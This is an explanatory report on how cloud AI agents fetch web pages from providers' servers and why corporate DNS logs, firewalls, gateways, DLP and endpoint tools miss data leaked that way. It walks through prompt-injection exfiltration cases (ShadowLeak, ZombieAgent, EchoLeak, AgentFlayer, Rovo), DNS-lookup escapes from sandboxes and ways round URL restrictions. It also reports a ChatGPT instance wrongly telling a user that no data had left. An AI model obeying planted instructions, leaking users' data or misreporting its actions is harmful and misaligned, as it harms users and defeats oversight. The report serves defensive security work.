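# Server-side browsing by AI agents and what corporate network monitoring cannot see

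## How cloud assistants browse, and how companies watch their own networks

In server-side browsing, an AI provider's own computers fetch web pages on a user's behalf. When someone asks OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, or Anthropic's, Claude, to look something up, a machine in a data centre opens the pages, the model reads them, and an answer appears on the user's screen. The user's own computer never contacts those websites.

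Cloud assistants can now read a company's mail and files, but the tools companies use to catch data leaving mostly run on employees' devices or at the edge of the office network. Traffic leaving a network is called egress. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider, and it is usually hidden among ordinary egress.

### One request, step by step

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out actions, so it can read mail and search the web, which a program that only produces text cannot do. If an employee types "summarise today's mail and check the facts online", the agent can read a message, pick out a figure that needs checking, run a search, read the results and choose the next step without further typing from the user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists navigating websites, filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and reading mail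 and document stores among the agent's functions, and gives 5 to 30 minutes as the usual length of a task.

The model in an AI agent outputs text. When it needs a web page, it produces a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a web address. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

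Who operates that other software depends on the tool. A developer who builds on Claude can define a tool, such as a database query, and run it in their own application. Anthropic's servers execute the calls for web search and for the "web fetch" tool, which retrieves a given address. One request from a customer's application may set off several searches in a row. The application takes no part in them and normally has no record of them until it receives the response, which lists the calls and results.

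The mail part of the request depends on a connector, an authorised link that lets an assistant read a user's mail, files or other business accounts. OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps". Most connectors use OAuth, a standard under which the employee signs in at the mail service and approves a set of permissions. The mail service then issues a token, a revocable digital key, to the assistant's provider. The provider never receives the password, and it can use the token without going through the employee's laptop.

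Customers can link Claude to outside services by adding custom connectors, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, these connections start from Anthropic's cloud in every version of Claude, including those installed on the user's computer. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. According to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the app platform runs inside OpenAI's cloud network, and all app traffic leaves from address ranges that OpenAI publishes.

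The employee's mail travels from the mail service to the AI provider, the web searches travel from the AI provider to the web, and the model works with both in a single conversation. Some mixing of mail and web searches is normal. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web search queries. For example, a search to check a figure in an email may well contain that figure.

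### How fetching a page can send data out

Opening a web page sends information as well as retrieving it, because the request has to specify which page the server should return, and the address can hold almost any text after the name of the site. An OpenAI help page on links that ChatGPT generates gives the harmless example of a link to a car search service, which helps the user find a car but also reveals to the service that the user lives in London.

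An attacker can use the same property deliberately. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an address on an attacker's site that ends in "collect?data=" followed by something private, such as an email address or the title of a document. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so once the assistant requests this one, the attacker can read the private value in the log, even if the page itself is blank. The attacker does not need to install anything on the victim's computer or break into the mail account, because the assistant already has legitimate access to the mail.

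Attackers still have to get the assistant to make the request, which they do through indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in content the assistant reads, and it follows them as if the user had given them. This can work because the user's request, emails and web pages all reach the language model as one sequence of words, and training models to obey only the user's request has worked imperfectly. In an example on OpenAI's agent help page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking the user's calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website.

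When an employee asks the assistant to "summarise today's mail", the attack is even easier, because anyone can send the employee an email. The instructions can be in white text on a white background, which the employee will not notice but the model will read. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated *ShadowLeak*, which used a single email of this kind against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature.

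Both providers acknowledge the danger in their documentation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns developers that the tool poses exfiltration risks wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, as it would in an inbox. Anthropic therefore bars Claude from composing new addresses, and the tool fetches only those that have already appeared in the conversation, such as ones the user typed or a search returned. OpenAI instead checks, before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, whether a web crawler with no access to user conversations has already recorded that exact address. If it hasn't, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning.

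These rules make it much harder to append a stolen address or document title to a link, but they probably do not prevent every leak. An attacker could publish 26 innocuous pages, one for each letter, and plant instructions to visit them in an order that spells out a stolen word. Every address would be public and already in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges a "residual risk" and suggests that worried customers restrict the tool to known domains or turn it off.

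### Three places a request can start

Whether anyone at the company could notice such a request depends largely on which computer sends it.

The request may come from the user's own device. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that Web Fetch runs on the employee's machine in a configuration of the Claude Desktop app where the employer chooses the provider that runs the model. The app checks every address, including any the site redirects to, against a list of hosts that the employer allows. The corporate firewall is a separate, outer layer and can still block a host on that list. OpenAI's comparable product is the browser inside its desktop app, described in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A client-side leak occurs when a request from the user's own browser or app carries data out. In a well-known form, the assistant's answer includes an image whose address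 contains the private data, and the user's browser sends that address when it tries to display the image.

The second possibility is that browsing happens in the provider's cloud. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate remote computer, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions, that clicks through websites and fills in forms for the user. It keeps working after the user closes the laptop or switches off the phone. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it visits a new site in this browser, though users can relax that setting. Cowork, Anthropic's equivalent for office work, can also run in the cloud, in isolated environments on Anthropic's own servers, outside the customer's network.

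Finally, the request may start from a server that the customer runs. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a beta feature for companies that build their own agents. Claude still runs at Anthropic and produces tool calls. A program on the customer's infrastructure, the "worker", collects each task from a queue, runs the calls locally and posts the results back. If a call opens a web page, the request leaves through the customer's own network, where the company's network policies, audit logging and security tools stay in place, as The Decoder reported. However, the worker sends tool inputs and outputs outside the company to Anthropic, because the model needs them to choose its next step.

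A single product can fall into more than one of these categories. In the Claude Desktop configuration just described, Web Fetch runs on the device, while the standard version of Web Search runs at the model provider. The company's list of allowed hosts restricts Web Fetch but not this version of Web Search, which needs no firewall rule beyond the one that lets the app reach the model. OpenAI's developer guidance describes a similar split within one agent, with some tool connections starting from the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's service. An administrator who wants to know where traffic originates has to check each tool separately.

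### What each monitoring tool records

Corporate monitoring developed around requests from employees' devices. Suppose someone in the office clicks a link to an unfamiliar site, and the link's URL contains a customer's name.

Before the laptop can connect, it has to look up the site's numeric address through a DNS server, usually one the company operates or pays for. **DNS logs** on that server record which device looked up which name, and when. They leave out everything after the site's name in the web address, so the customer's name doesn't appear unless the attacker has put it in the site's name, which is possible. The logs are cheap to keep and good for spotting a site that nobody at the company has visited before.

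The connection then passes through the **firewall**, which allows or blocks traffic between the internal network and the internet according to set rules. Its log typically records the numeric addresses at both ends, the time and the amount of data. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a browser, so a firewall that does not decrypt traffic cannot see which page the laptop requested. It can often see the name of the site, because many connections still reveal it as they open.

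To read more than that, companies use a **secure web gateway**, a corporate proxy that filters and logs employees' web traffic. Many gateways perform TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic so that software can examine its content. The IT department first installs the company's own certificate on every managed device so that the devices trust the gateway. The gateway can then end the laptop's encrypted connection, read the request and open a second encrypted connection to the website. Because the gateway can log the full address, including the customer's name, it is the tool best suited to catching data hidden in a link. It still misses some traffic, because companies often exempt banking and medical sites for privacy reasons and some applications don't work with a substitute certificate.

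**Data-loss prevention** (DLP) software looks for sensitive data being moved and can block the transfer. It often runs inside the gateway, but companies also put it on mail servers and laptops. It compares content with patterns, such as the format of a payment card number, or with fingerprints of confidential documents. A lone customer name in a web address might not match anything, and simple encoding can disguise data that would otherwise match.

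**Endpoint monitoring** runs on the laptop itself and records processes, files and connections. It can show whether the browser or another program contacted the site, and which files were open at about that time. Unlike the office firewall, it still works when the employee takes the laptop home, but it covers only the machines on which the company has installed it.

All these records can end up in a **SIEM**, a system that collects security logs from many sources and searches them for signs of attack. Combining logs helps it detect suspicious sequences of events that would not stand out individually, such as a first-ever DNS lookup for a site followed within seconds by a large upload from a finance laptop. A SIEM relies on its sources' records, so it misses any event that none of them recorded.

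All six rely on company data leaving through a device or network that the company controls. That was true of the clicked link, because the laptop made the request. A request from a provider's data centre bypasses both, although the employee's exchange with the assistant still crosses the company's network. Radware says web gateways and endpoint monitoring cannot see or intercept that kind of leak. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim follows from where the monitoring takes place.

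Business software had weakened the assumption well before assistants could browse. One vendor's sales database may send contact records to another vendor's mailing service every night without the data passing through the customer's firewall. These transfers often use the same kind of OAuth authorisation as connectors. Companies adapted by collecting audit logs from the applications and reviewing which connections between applications their employees had approved. That works fairly well when the destination is fixed, because an administrator can look it up and decide in advance whether to trust it. But an agent with web access chooses its destinations as it works, partly based on text written by strangers.

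## Where each request travels and which tools can see it

In this fictional example, a company has just hired Marta Lindqvist. Tom, who works in HR, has an email in his inbox with her name and home address, 8 Harbour Row, and another from an attacker with planted instructions. He opens a cloud assistant in the browser on his work laptop and types, "Summarise today's mail about new starters and check the details online." The provider's safeguards fail, and the assistant follows the planted instructions and sends Marta's name and address to the attacker's server.

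### Five hops

The first hop carries Tom's prompt, encrypted with TLS, from his browser to the AI provider. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* lists ordinary encrypted web requests and secure WebSockets, connections that stay open so that either side can send at any time. The request contains Tom's sentence and whatever identifies his account and the conversation. It doesn't contain Marta's record, because Tom asked about his mail without pasting any of it.

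In the second hop, the provider's server sends the mail service a search request with the OAuth token that Tom approved when he set up the connector. The mail service returns the matching messages, including Marta's record and the attacker's email. TLS also protects this connection between the provider and the mail service. Tom may see no sign of this. Anthropic says Claude can call connector tools in Research mode without asking for further approval.

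The third hop stays inside the provider. The model outputs a tool call for a page on the attacker's site, with Marta's name and address written into the web address, and the provider's browsing software receives it. The provider controls any encryption at this step, and the customer has no key. Anthropic's web fetch tool rejects web addresses longer than 250 characters, but a name and a street fit easily. The attacker may have few other ways to get the record out. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* states that the feature uses only read actions in connected apps, so planted instructions cannot make it email the record.

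The leak happens at the fourth hop, when the provider's computer looks up the attacker's domain through a DNS server the provider chose, opens a TLS connection to the attacker's server and requests the page. TLS now hides Marta's address from everyone except the provider and the attacker. The attacker's server logs the requested address, and no agreement between the company and the provider applies to that log. Anthropic warns in its web fetch documentation that website publishers may keep anything that arrives in the address, even when a customer uses the tool under zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep the content of the customer's requests.

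The fifth hop carries the answer back to Tom's browser, encrypted with TLS like the prompt. The answer summarises his mail, probably naming Marta because he asked about new starters, and may include notes on what the assistant did.

Only the prompt and the answer pass through equipment the company owns. The mailbox read travels between the provider and the mail service, the tool call between two programs at the provider, and the request that leaks Marta's address between the provider and the attacker. When the task runs in OpenAI's cloud browser, the address would still reach the attacker even if Tom turned off his laptop, or the company disconnected its whole office from the internet, after he pressed Enter.

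The mailbox read is an exception at companies that keep the connector's server on their own private network. Anthropic tells these companies to open the firewall to its published addresses so that Claude can connect from outside, and the firewall can then log those connections. The log entry would show an Anthropic address but would not identify the employee. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, Anthropic does not forward users' IP addresses or user IDs to connector servers, so these servers can tell users apart only if each user signs in through OAuth.

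### What each tool records at each hop

The table assumes that the company manages Tom's laptop, that its secure web gateway inspects TLS traffic, that its DLP software runs in the gateway, and that its mail is hosted in the cloud. "Seen" means the tool can read and log the content. "Partly seen" means it records only that a connection was made, or keeps only fragments of the content. "Unseen" means it records nothing. The table counts only records from the company's own network and devices.

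| Monitoring tool | 1. Prompt | 2. Mailbox read | 3. Tool call | 4. Request to attacker | 5. Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS logs | Partly seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Firewall | Partly seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Partly seen |
| Secure web gateway | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen |
| DLP | Partly seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Partly seen |
| Endpoint monitoring | Partly seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Partly seen |
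| SIEM | Partly seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Partly seen |

All eighteen marks in the middle three columns are there because the traffic does not pass through anything on which the company could install a tool.

Tom's laptop has to look up the provider's domain before it can send the prompt, so the DNS log records that domain and the time of the lookup. The answer comes back over the connection that is already open, so it adds no DNS entry. The firewall's entries look much the same whether or not the assistant has leaked something.

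The gateway's two "seen" marks would drop to "partly seen" if decryption were turned off. Administrators could still write rules based on the user's identity, the IP address and the site's name, as Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)* explains.

The marks may also drop if Tom switches from the browser to an app. The ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps use certificate pinning, so they accept only certificates on a built-in list and reject the substitute that an inspecting gateway presents. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells companies that want inspection to add their own certificates to that list and distribute them to every device. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice for certificate errors in the Mac app gives an easier option, which is to turn off inspection for all OpenAI's public domains if possible. This fixes the app, but the company can no longer inspect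 the text of the conversations.

DLP software scans the prompt and the answer but usually keeps a record only when something matches a rule. Tom's prompt contains nothing sensitive. The answer might trigger an alert if it repeats Marta's address, but the alert would show an HR employee receiving HR data, which is a normal part of his job.

Endpoint monitoring records that the browser connected to the provider, but normally not the text exchanged. Companies can monitor Anthropic's Cowork more closely when a session runs on the user's computer. The agent's code then runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, where the company can install its own endpoint sensor. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes this as a beta feature that does not cover cloud sessions. Even in a local session, Cowork's web fetch tool runs on Anthropic's servers,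 so a sensor in the virtual machine would miss the tool's requests to websites.

The SIEM has whatever the other tools forward to it. The gateway, for example, may forward a line about each request without its full text. The SIEM is also the only listed tool that can accept records from outside the company, such as the mail service's audit log or an export from the AI provider. Those records could fill some of the middle columns, but the company would depend on what each vendor chose to record.

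### Is "blind" the right word?

A gateway that inspects traffic can read much of the conversation around the request to the attacker, but it cannot see the request itself. Radware's description of this type of leak as "Blind to enterprise controls" is accurate for that request.

Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) explains how one such product does this. When a request reaches the gateway, the software matches it to a known application and then to an action, such as sending a prompt to ChatGPT. It then extracts the prompt, the response and the conversation's identifier. ChatGPT streams its response a few words at a time, and the software joins the pieces. A security team can use the identifier to pull up the whole conversation. Cloudflare sells this product, but the method is plausible, and any gateway that holds the decrypted traffic could do something similar.

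The stream also contains many messages that are not part of the answer. Cloudflare calls them metadata and doesn't say what is in them. If they included the address of each page the assistant opened, Tom's company could find the leak in its own gateway log.

Something close to this happens for companies that build their own software on a provider's developer interface. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer turns on streaming with the web fetch tool, the stream delivers the address Claude is about to open, pauses while Anthropic's servers fetch the page, and then delivers the page's contents. The customer's application therefore receives the leaking address in full at about the moment the request goes out. That is probably too late to stop the request, but early enough to raise an alarm within seconds.

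OpenAI's developer interface gives less by default. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, the response includes an entry for each search and each page the model opens, but the citations in the answer show only the most relevant pages. To get every address the model consulted, a developer has to request an extra field, "sources". These customers can see the model's browsing if someone stores the responses and reads them.

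Tom uses the ordinary ChatGPT-style app, for which OpenAI promises less in its documentation. OpenAI says users can follow a deep research task as it runs, and that the finished report includes a section on the sources used and a history of the activity. This information must reach the browser, so the gateway may well have a copy. However, OpenAI does not describe it as a full list of requested addresses, and a summary written for a reader can easily leave out a page that contributed nothing to the report. When Radware tested ChatGPT in 2025, it found that the leak left nothing visible in the user's interface.

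Even if the address appears in the stream, it may be hard to find. The Cloudflare product extracts prompts and responses, so an address in a metadata message could pass through without any rule examining it. The format of these messages is also undocumented, as Cloudflare says of such services' interfaces in general, so a search that works today may fail after the next update. A single research task can consult hundreds of sources, which leaves many addresses to check. The attacker can also have the model encode the record first, as Radware did, so that neither "Lindqvist" nor "Harbour Row" appears in the address. An investigator who already knew the attacker's domain might find it by searching the gateway's logs, but an automatic alert on the day seems unlikely.

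### The same leak from a different computer

Which tools can see a request depends heavily on whether a computer that the company controls sends it. The table compares requests sent from the provider's data centre, a customer's server, and an employee's device, where the sender may be a browser or an assistant's app.

| | Provider's data centre | Customer's server | Employee's device |
|---|---|---|---|
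| Source address in the attacker's log | The provider's | The company's | The company's, or the employee's home connection |
| Company DNS log | No entry | Attacker's domain | Attacker's domain, if the device uses company DNS |
| Gateway log | No entry | Domain, and full address with TLS inspection | The same, if traffic passes through the gateway |
| Endpoint monitoring | No entry | Connection, if the company has installed it there | Connection, and the program that made it |
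| Blocking the domain at the company firewall | No effect | Stops the request | Stops it on the company network |

Suppose first that Tom's company uses Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes. Claude still follows the planted instructions, but a worker program on the company's own server carries out the tool call, so the request to the attacker leaves through the company's proxy. The proxy logs the time, the attacker's domain and, with TLS inspection, the full address containing Marta's details. DLP might miss the details if the model has encoded them, but the log entry remains. If the attacker's domain appears on a list of hostile sites three weeks later, the security team can search the log for it and find out what was sent. The entry identifies the server, not Tom, so the team still has to match its time against the agent's sessions.

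In a client-side leak, Tom's own browser, not the assistant, contacts the attacker when it tries to display an image in the answer. All six kinds of tool could record this request. Providers can also intervene because they control what their own apps display. Radware notes that providers often restrict images to a short list of trusted sites, but in 2025 it found no comparable restriction on the addresses that ChatGPT's agent could open by itself. OpenAI now deals with that gap by checking addresses against those that a web crawler has already recorded.

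Even a request sent from a device may not show network tools which site it is going to, because a recent extension of TLS called encrypted client hello hides the site's name. Broadcom, which sells web gateways, reports that for many sites hosted by Cloudflare, its gateway receives a generic Cloudflare name instead of the real one. Cloudflare turned the feature on for its free customers in September 2024, so an attacker can use it with a free account.

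Assistants' apps can also fetch pages from the device by design. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fetches a page from the user's machine, the destination logs the user's own IP address and the local firewall rules apply. The agent can also open anything else that the machine can reach, including internal wikis and the office router's settings page. If a company moves browsing onto its own network to monitor it, an agent following planted instructions can therefore reach internal systems.

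Traffic from a desktop app does not necessarily all go through the corporate proxy. Anthropic's *Network proxy* covers the version of Claude Desktop in which the employer chooses the model provider. It lists three parts of the product that make connections: the app itself, the agent engine inside it and the isolated shell where the agent runs commands. They do not all find the proxy in the same way, and their restrictions also vary. According to Anthropic's *Web tools*, commands that the agent runs in the app's programming sessions on Windows can reach any host that the company's network allows, even if the host is not on the app's own list of permitted hosts. The main remaining barrier is the corporate firewall, which still restricts these commands.

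Cowork's built-in browser sends traffic from the user's machine, even when the user directs the session from a phone, while its web fetch tool sends traffic from Anthropic. A company can use Cowork's network egress permissions to list the domains the agent may contact, but Anthropic states that these permissions do not apply to web fetch, web search or connectors. An administrator who restricts the list to ten domains could reasonably but wrongly think that the agent cannot reach pages on any other domain.

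### Why blocking the domain does not help

When a security team learns that a domain is hostile, it normally blocks it at the firewall and on the company's DNS server within minutes. In Tom's case, neither block stops the request to the attacker. The firewall can drop only packets that pass through it, and this request goes from one data centre to another. The DNS server can block lookups of the domain, but the provider's computer never queries that server. The blocks are still useful because they prevent employees from clicking through to the site and prevent client-side leaks to it.

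The firewall could block the AI provider instead, but that would cut off both the prompt and the answer, making the whole service unusable. OpenAI lists the domains to block for its apps and warns that blocking them shuts out every user, on both company and personal accounts. Blocking the provider might not stop a leak in progress, because a cloud task can continue without a connection to the user.

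Companies that inspect traffic have a finer control. Their gateway can add a header, an extra line of information, to each ChatGPT request to list the workspaces the company approves, and OpenAI then refuses access to any others. This keeps Tom from using a personal account at work, but it doesn't affect which sites the assistant visits once he has signed in to an approved workspace. A block on the attacker's domain has to take effect at the provider, where the request starts. OpenAI has let workspace owners request blocks on particular sites for ChatGPT agent.

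### What the destination site can tell

AI providers publish ways to recognise their traffic, but these are designed for the websites that receive the requests, not for corporate security teams.

The simplest identifier is the user agent, a line of text in which a program identifies itself to a site. OpenAI uses "ChatGPT-User" when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request, and other names for the crawlers that collect pages for search or training. A site owner can use these names to count or block visits, but can't rely on them alone. Centinel Analytica, which sells bot detection, points out that anyone can send the same text.

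An address in a published range is harder to fake. OpenAI lists the IP addresses its products use, and a site can check each visitor's address against the list. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a match identifies traffic from a network that OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace". Requests from thousands of companies may come from the same ranges.

Signed requests give the strongest proof of who sent them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests under a web standard called HTTP Message Signatures. OpenAI holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. Each request has three headers, which name ChatGPT as the sender, list what the signature covers, and contain the signature. The site, or a service such as Cloudflare or Akamai that protects it, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

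In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison captured the headers of one such request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the site's name, the type of request and the path, which is the part of the address after the site's name. It was valid for one hour and included an identifier for OpenAI's key and a random value that makes each signature unique. Nothing in it identified a user or an employer. If the planted instructions had put Marta's record in the path of a request like this, the attacker would have received the record with OpenAI's signature attached.

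All of this information goes to the destination, which in Tom's case belongs to the attacker. The attacker might find it useful, because a site that can recognise an assistant can show it a different page from the one people see. Tom's company receives no copy of the request, so it has no user agent to read and no signature to check. Loading OpenAI's address ranges into its firewall would not reveal the leak, because the leaking request never reaches the firewall. The ranges help a company only when it runs the destination itself, for example a connector server that should accept visits only from OpenAI.

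If the police later seized the attacker's server and gave the company its log, the entry for the request would contain a time, an IP address belonging to the provider and Marta's details. Those details might identify her employer, but the company would need the provider's records to connect the request with Tom's conversation.

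## Demonstrated leaks from providers' servers

Tom's case closely follows ShadowLeak, an attack Radware demonstrated on ChatGPT in 2025. With web browsing on, the researchers connected a Gmail account to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources and writes a report. They then emailed themselves hidden instructions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). As in Tom's case, OpenAI's computers sent a new employee's name and address to an outside server. Nobody had to open the planted email, and Radware says the user saw no sign of the transfer.

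In early versions of the attack, the agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, as well as several disguised ones. It was fairly easy to get the agent to treat the task as legitimate, but harder to get it to open a suspicious address, and in some attempts it opened the address but left out the data. Radware eventually wrote an email that combined an official-sounding pretext, pressure to keep trying and a way of disguising the data. It reports a 100% success rate in "repeated tests".

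The post does not give the number of tests. If the method worked in ten out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level; if it worked in a hundred out of a hundred, the rate could be as low as 97%. The reported success rate is also for a method that the researchers had tuned over several rounds. An attacker's first attempt would probably have succeeded less often, though the attacker could have rehearsed on their own account, as Radware did.

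Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes researchers' findings to companies, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. It tested only Gmail but argues that the same pattern would work with any connector that feeds text to Deep Research, including Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub. That is plausible, because the attack needed one agent that could both read private text and open web pages, and Gmail supplied only the text.

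### Earlier leaks through the user's browser

Radware contrasts ShadowLeak with two earlier demonstrations of client-side leaks, AgentFlayer and EchoLeak.

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a user uploads a document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. Invisible text in the document tells ChatGPT to search the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to services. ChatGPT then puts the keys into the address of an image in its answer. OpenAI's app checked image addresses before displaying the images, and it rejected the first server the researchers tried. They succeeded by moving the image to a large cloud storage service that the check accepted.

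The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the security company Aim Security discovered, also used an image but started with an email. Copilot's interface could load images only from approved domains, so the attack sent the request to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service fetched the attacker's address (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The data travelled first from the user's device to Microsoft and then to the attacker, whose log might show either Microsoft's servers or the victim's IP address. Radware's "client-side" label fits the first step better than the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Security published it on 11 June, a week before Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI.

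In both attacks, the victim's device sent the data out, so a gateway with TLS inspection could have logged the request. An automatic alert would have been less likely, because the traffic went to a reputable storage service or to Microsoft.

In both cases, customers depended on the provider to fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers did not have to act. With ShadowLeak, customers also could not tell from their own network logs whether the flaw had affected them.

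### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as received. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second leak from OpenAI's servers, which bypassed this restriction by using addresses that ChatGPT did not need to alter. Radware published *ZombieAgent* on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

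The basic attack again began with an email and ended with a request from OpenAI's cloud. Radware also tried leaking data through images in the user's browser. That method was less reliable and easier to block, so Radware concentrated on the server-side version, and attackers may well do the same.

Two extensions made ZombieAgent more serious than its predecessor. In the first, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT then leaked data in later conversations too. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by barring ChatGPT from using memory after connectors in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use connectors after memory.

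In the second, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which mailed the same malicious message to each address. These new messages would probably be the easiest part for a company to notice, because they arrive through its ordinary mail system, where filters and logs still work. The leak itself bypasses the company's network.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and sent an improved version of the attack three days later, again reporting a 100% success rate without giving the number of trials. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published only after the fix, so it gave customers no public warning during those 81 days.

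### Leaks that do not use the browsing tool

ChatGPT can also write code and run it in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. The security company Check Point reports in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) that ordinary connections from the container failed, but that it could still look up domain names. A lookup travels to a DNS server outside the container, so it can carry small pieces of data to whoever runs the domain. Check Point used these lookups to get data out and send commands in.

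For one demonstration, Check Point built a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment, which may be more useful to a thief than the raw file. ChatGPT did not ask permission to send anything, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, it answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the environment could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. An assistant's denial is therefore poor evidence in an investigation.

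This attack required more action from the victim than ShadowLeak did. The user had to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a website offering productivity tips, or open a custom version of ChatGPT built by an attacker. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

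The finding means that a customer's controls on web browsing cover only one way for data to leave. A company could have turned browsing off and still been exposed, and a list of every page the assistant opened would have missed the leak because the assistant did not open any.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar gap. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that an AWS service in which customers' AI agents run code still allowed DNS lookups in its "Sandbox" mode, which AWS had advertised as providing "complete isolation". BeyondTrust published this on 16 March and added on 22 April that AWS had closed the route. Two large providers had overlooked DNS, so other providers' code environments may be worth checking for the same gap.

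Data can also leave through services that the provider runs. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that moved files out of Claude's code environment through Anthropic's file-upload service. A rule that let the environment contact only Anthropic would not have stopped the attack.

Check Point reported another case in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could not contact each other directly, but they could all reach one internal service. One account's container could leave data there, and another's could read it moments later. An attacker with a ChatGPT account could have used this to collect a victim's data without the victim's container contacting any outside website, so even a complete log of that container's internet requests would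 not have shown the transfer.

### Other providers in 2026

In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around Anthropic's ban on Claude fetching web addresses it composes itself. The web fetch tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links revealed private details to the site. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so the attack did not need a mail connector.

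Paul's site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a security analyst who opened the same address in an ordinary browser would not have seen it. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. It has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetches. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes another leak from Claude that worked without connectors, in which three flaws together exposed a user's conversation history.

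PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, the AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. A user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and documents to an attacker's web address and opens it. PromptArmor treats leaks through images as a separate problem, which suggests that this request came from Atlassian's servers and not from the user's browser.

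The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. It needed only the tool that opens search results, which that setting left on. An administrator who checked the settings page would reasonably have believed that Rovo could not reach the web. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and said Rovo was still vulnerable when it published its findings more than two months later. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reported on 10 August that Atlassian had fixed a flaw in which a single crafted link made Rovo leak company data. That fix may not cover PromptArmor's attack, which began with a file.

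xAI's assistant, Grok, could also leak users' chats to an outside address, and was still doing so in August, two months after xAI learned of the problem, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

Some attacks combine a request from the user's device with one from the provider's server. In June, the security company Varonis (2026) published SearchLeak, an attack that could take emails, security codes and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and that the attack exploited a flaw in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The flaw, a server-side request forgery, let an attacker make Bing's servers fetch an address. A company's gateway might have recorded the click, but it could not have recorded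 a request from Bing to the attacker.

### How far to trust the reports

Most of these findings come from security vendors like Radware. Check Point's head of research told The Hacker News (2026) "don't assume AI tools are secure by default". The advice is sensible, but Check Point also has a commercial interest in giving it.

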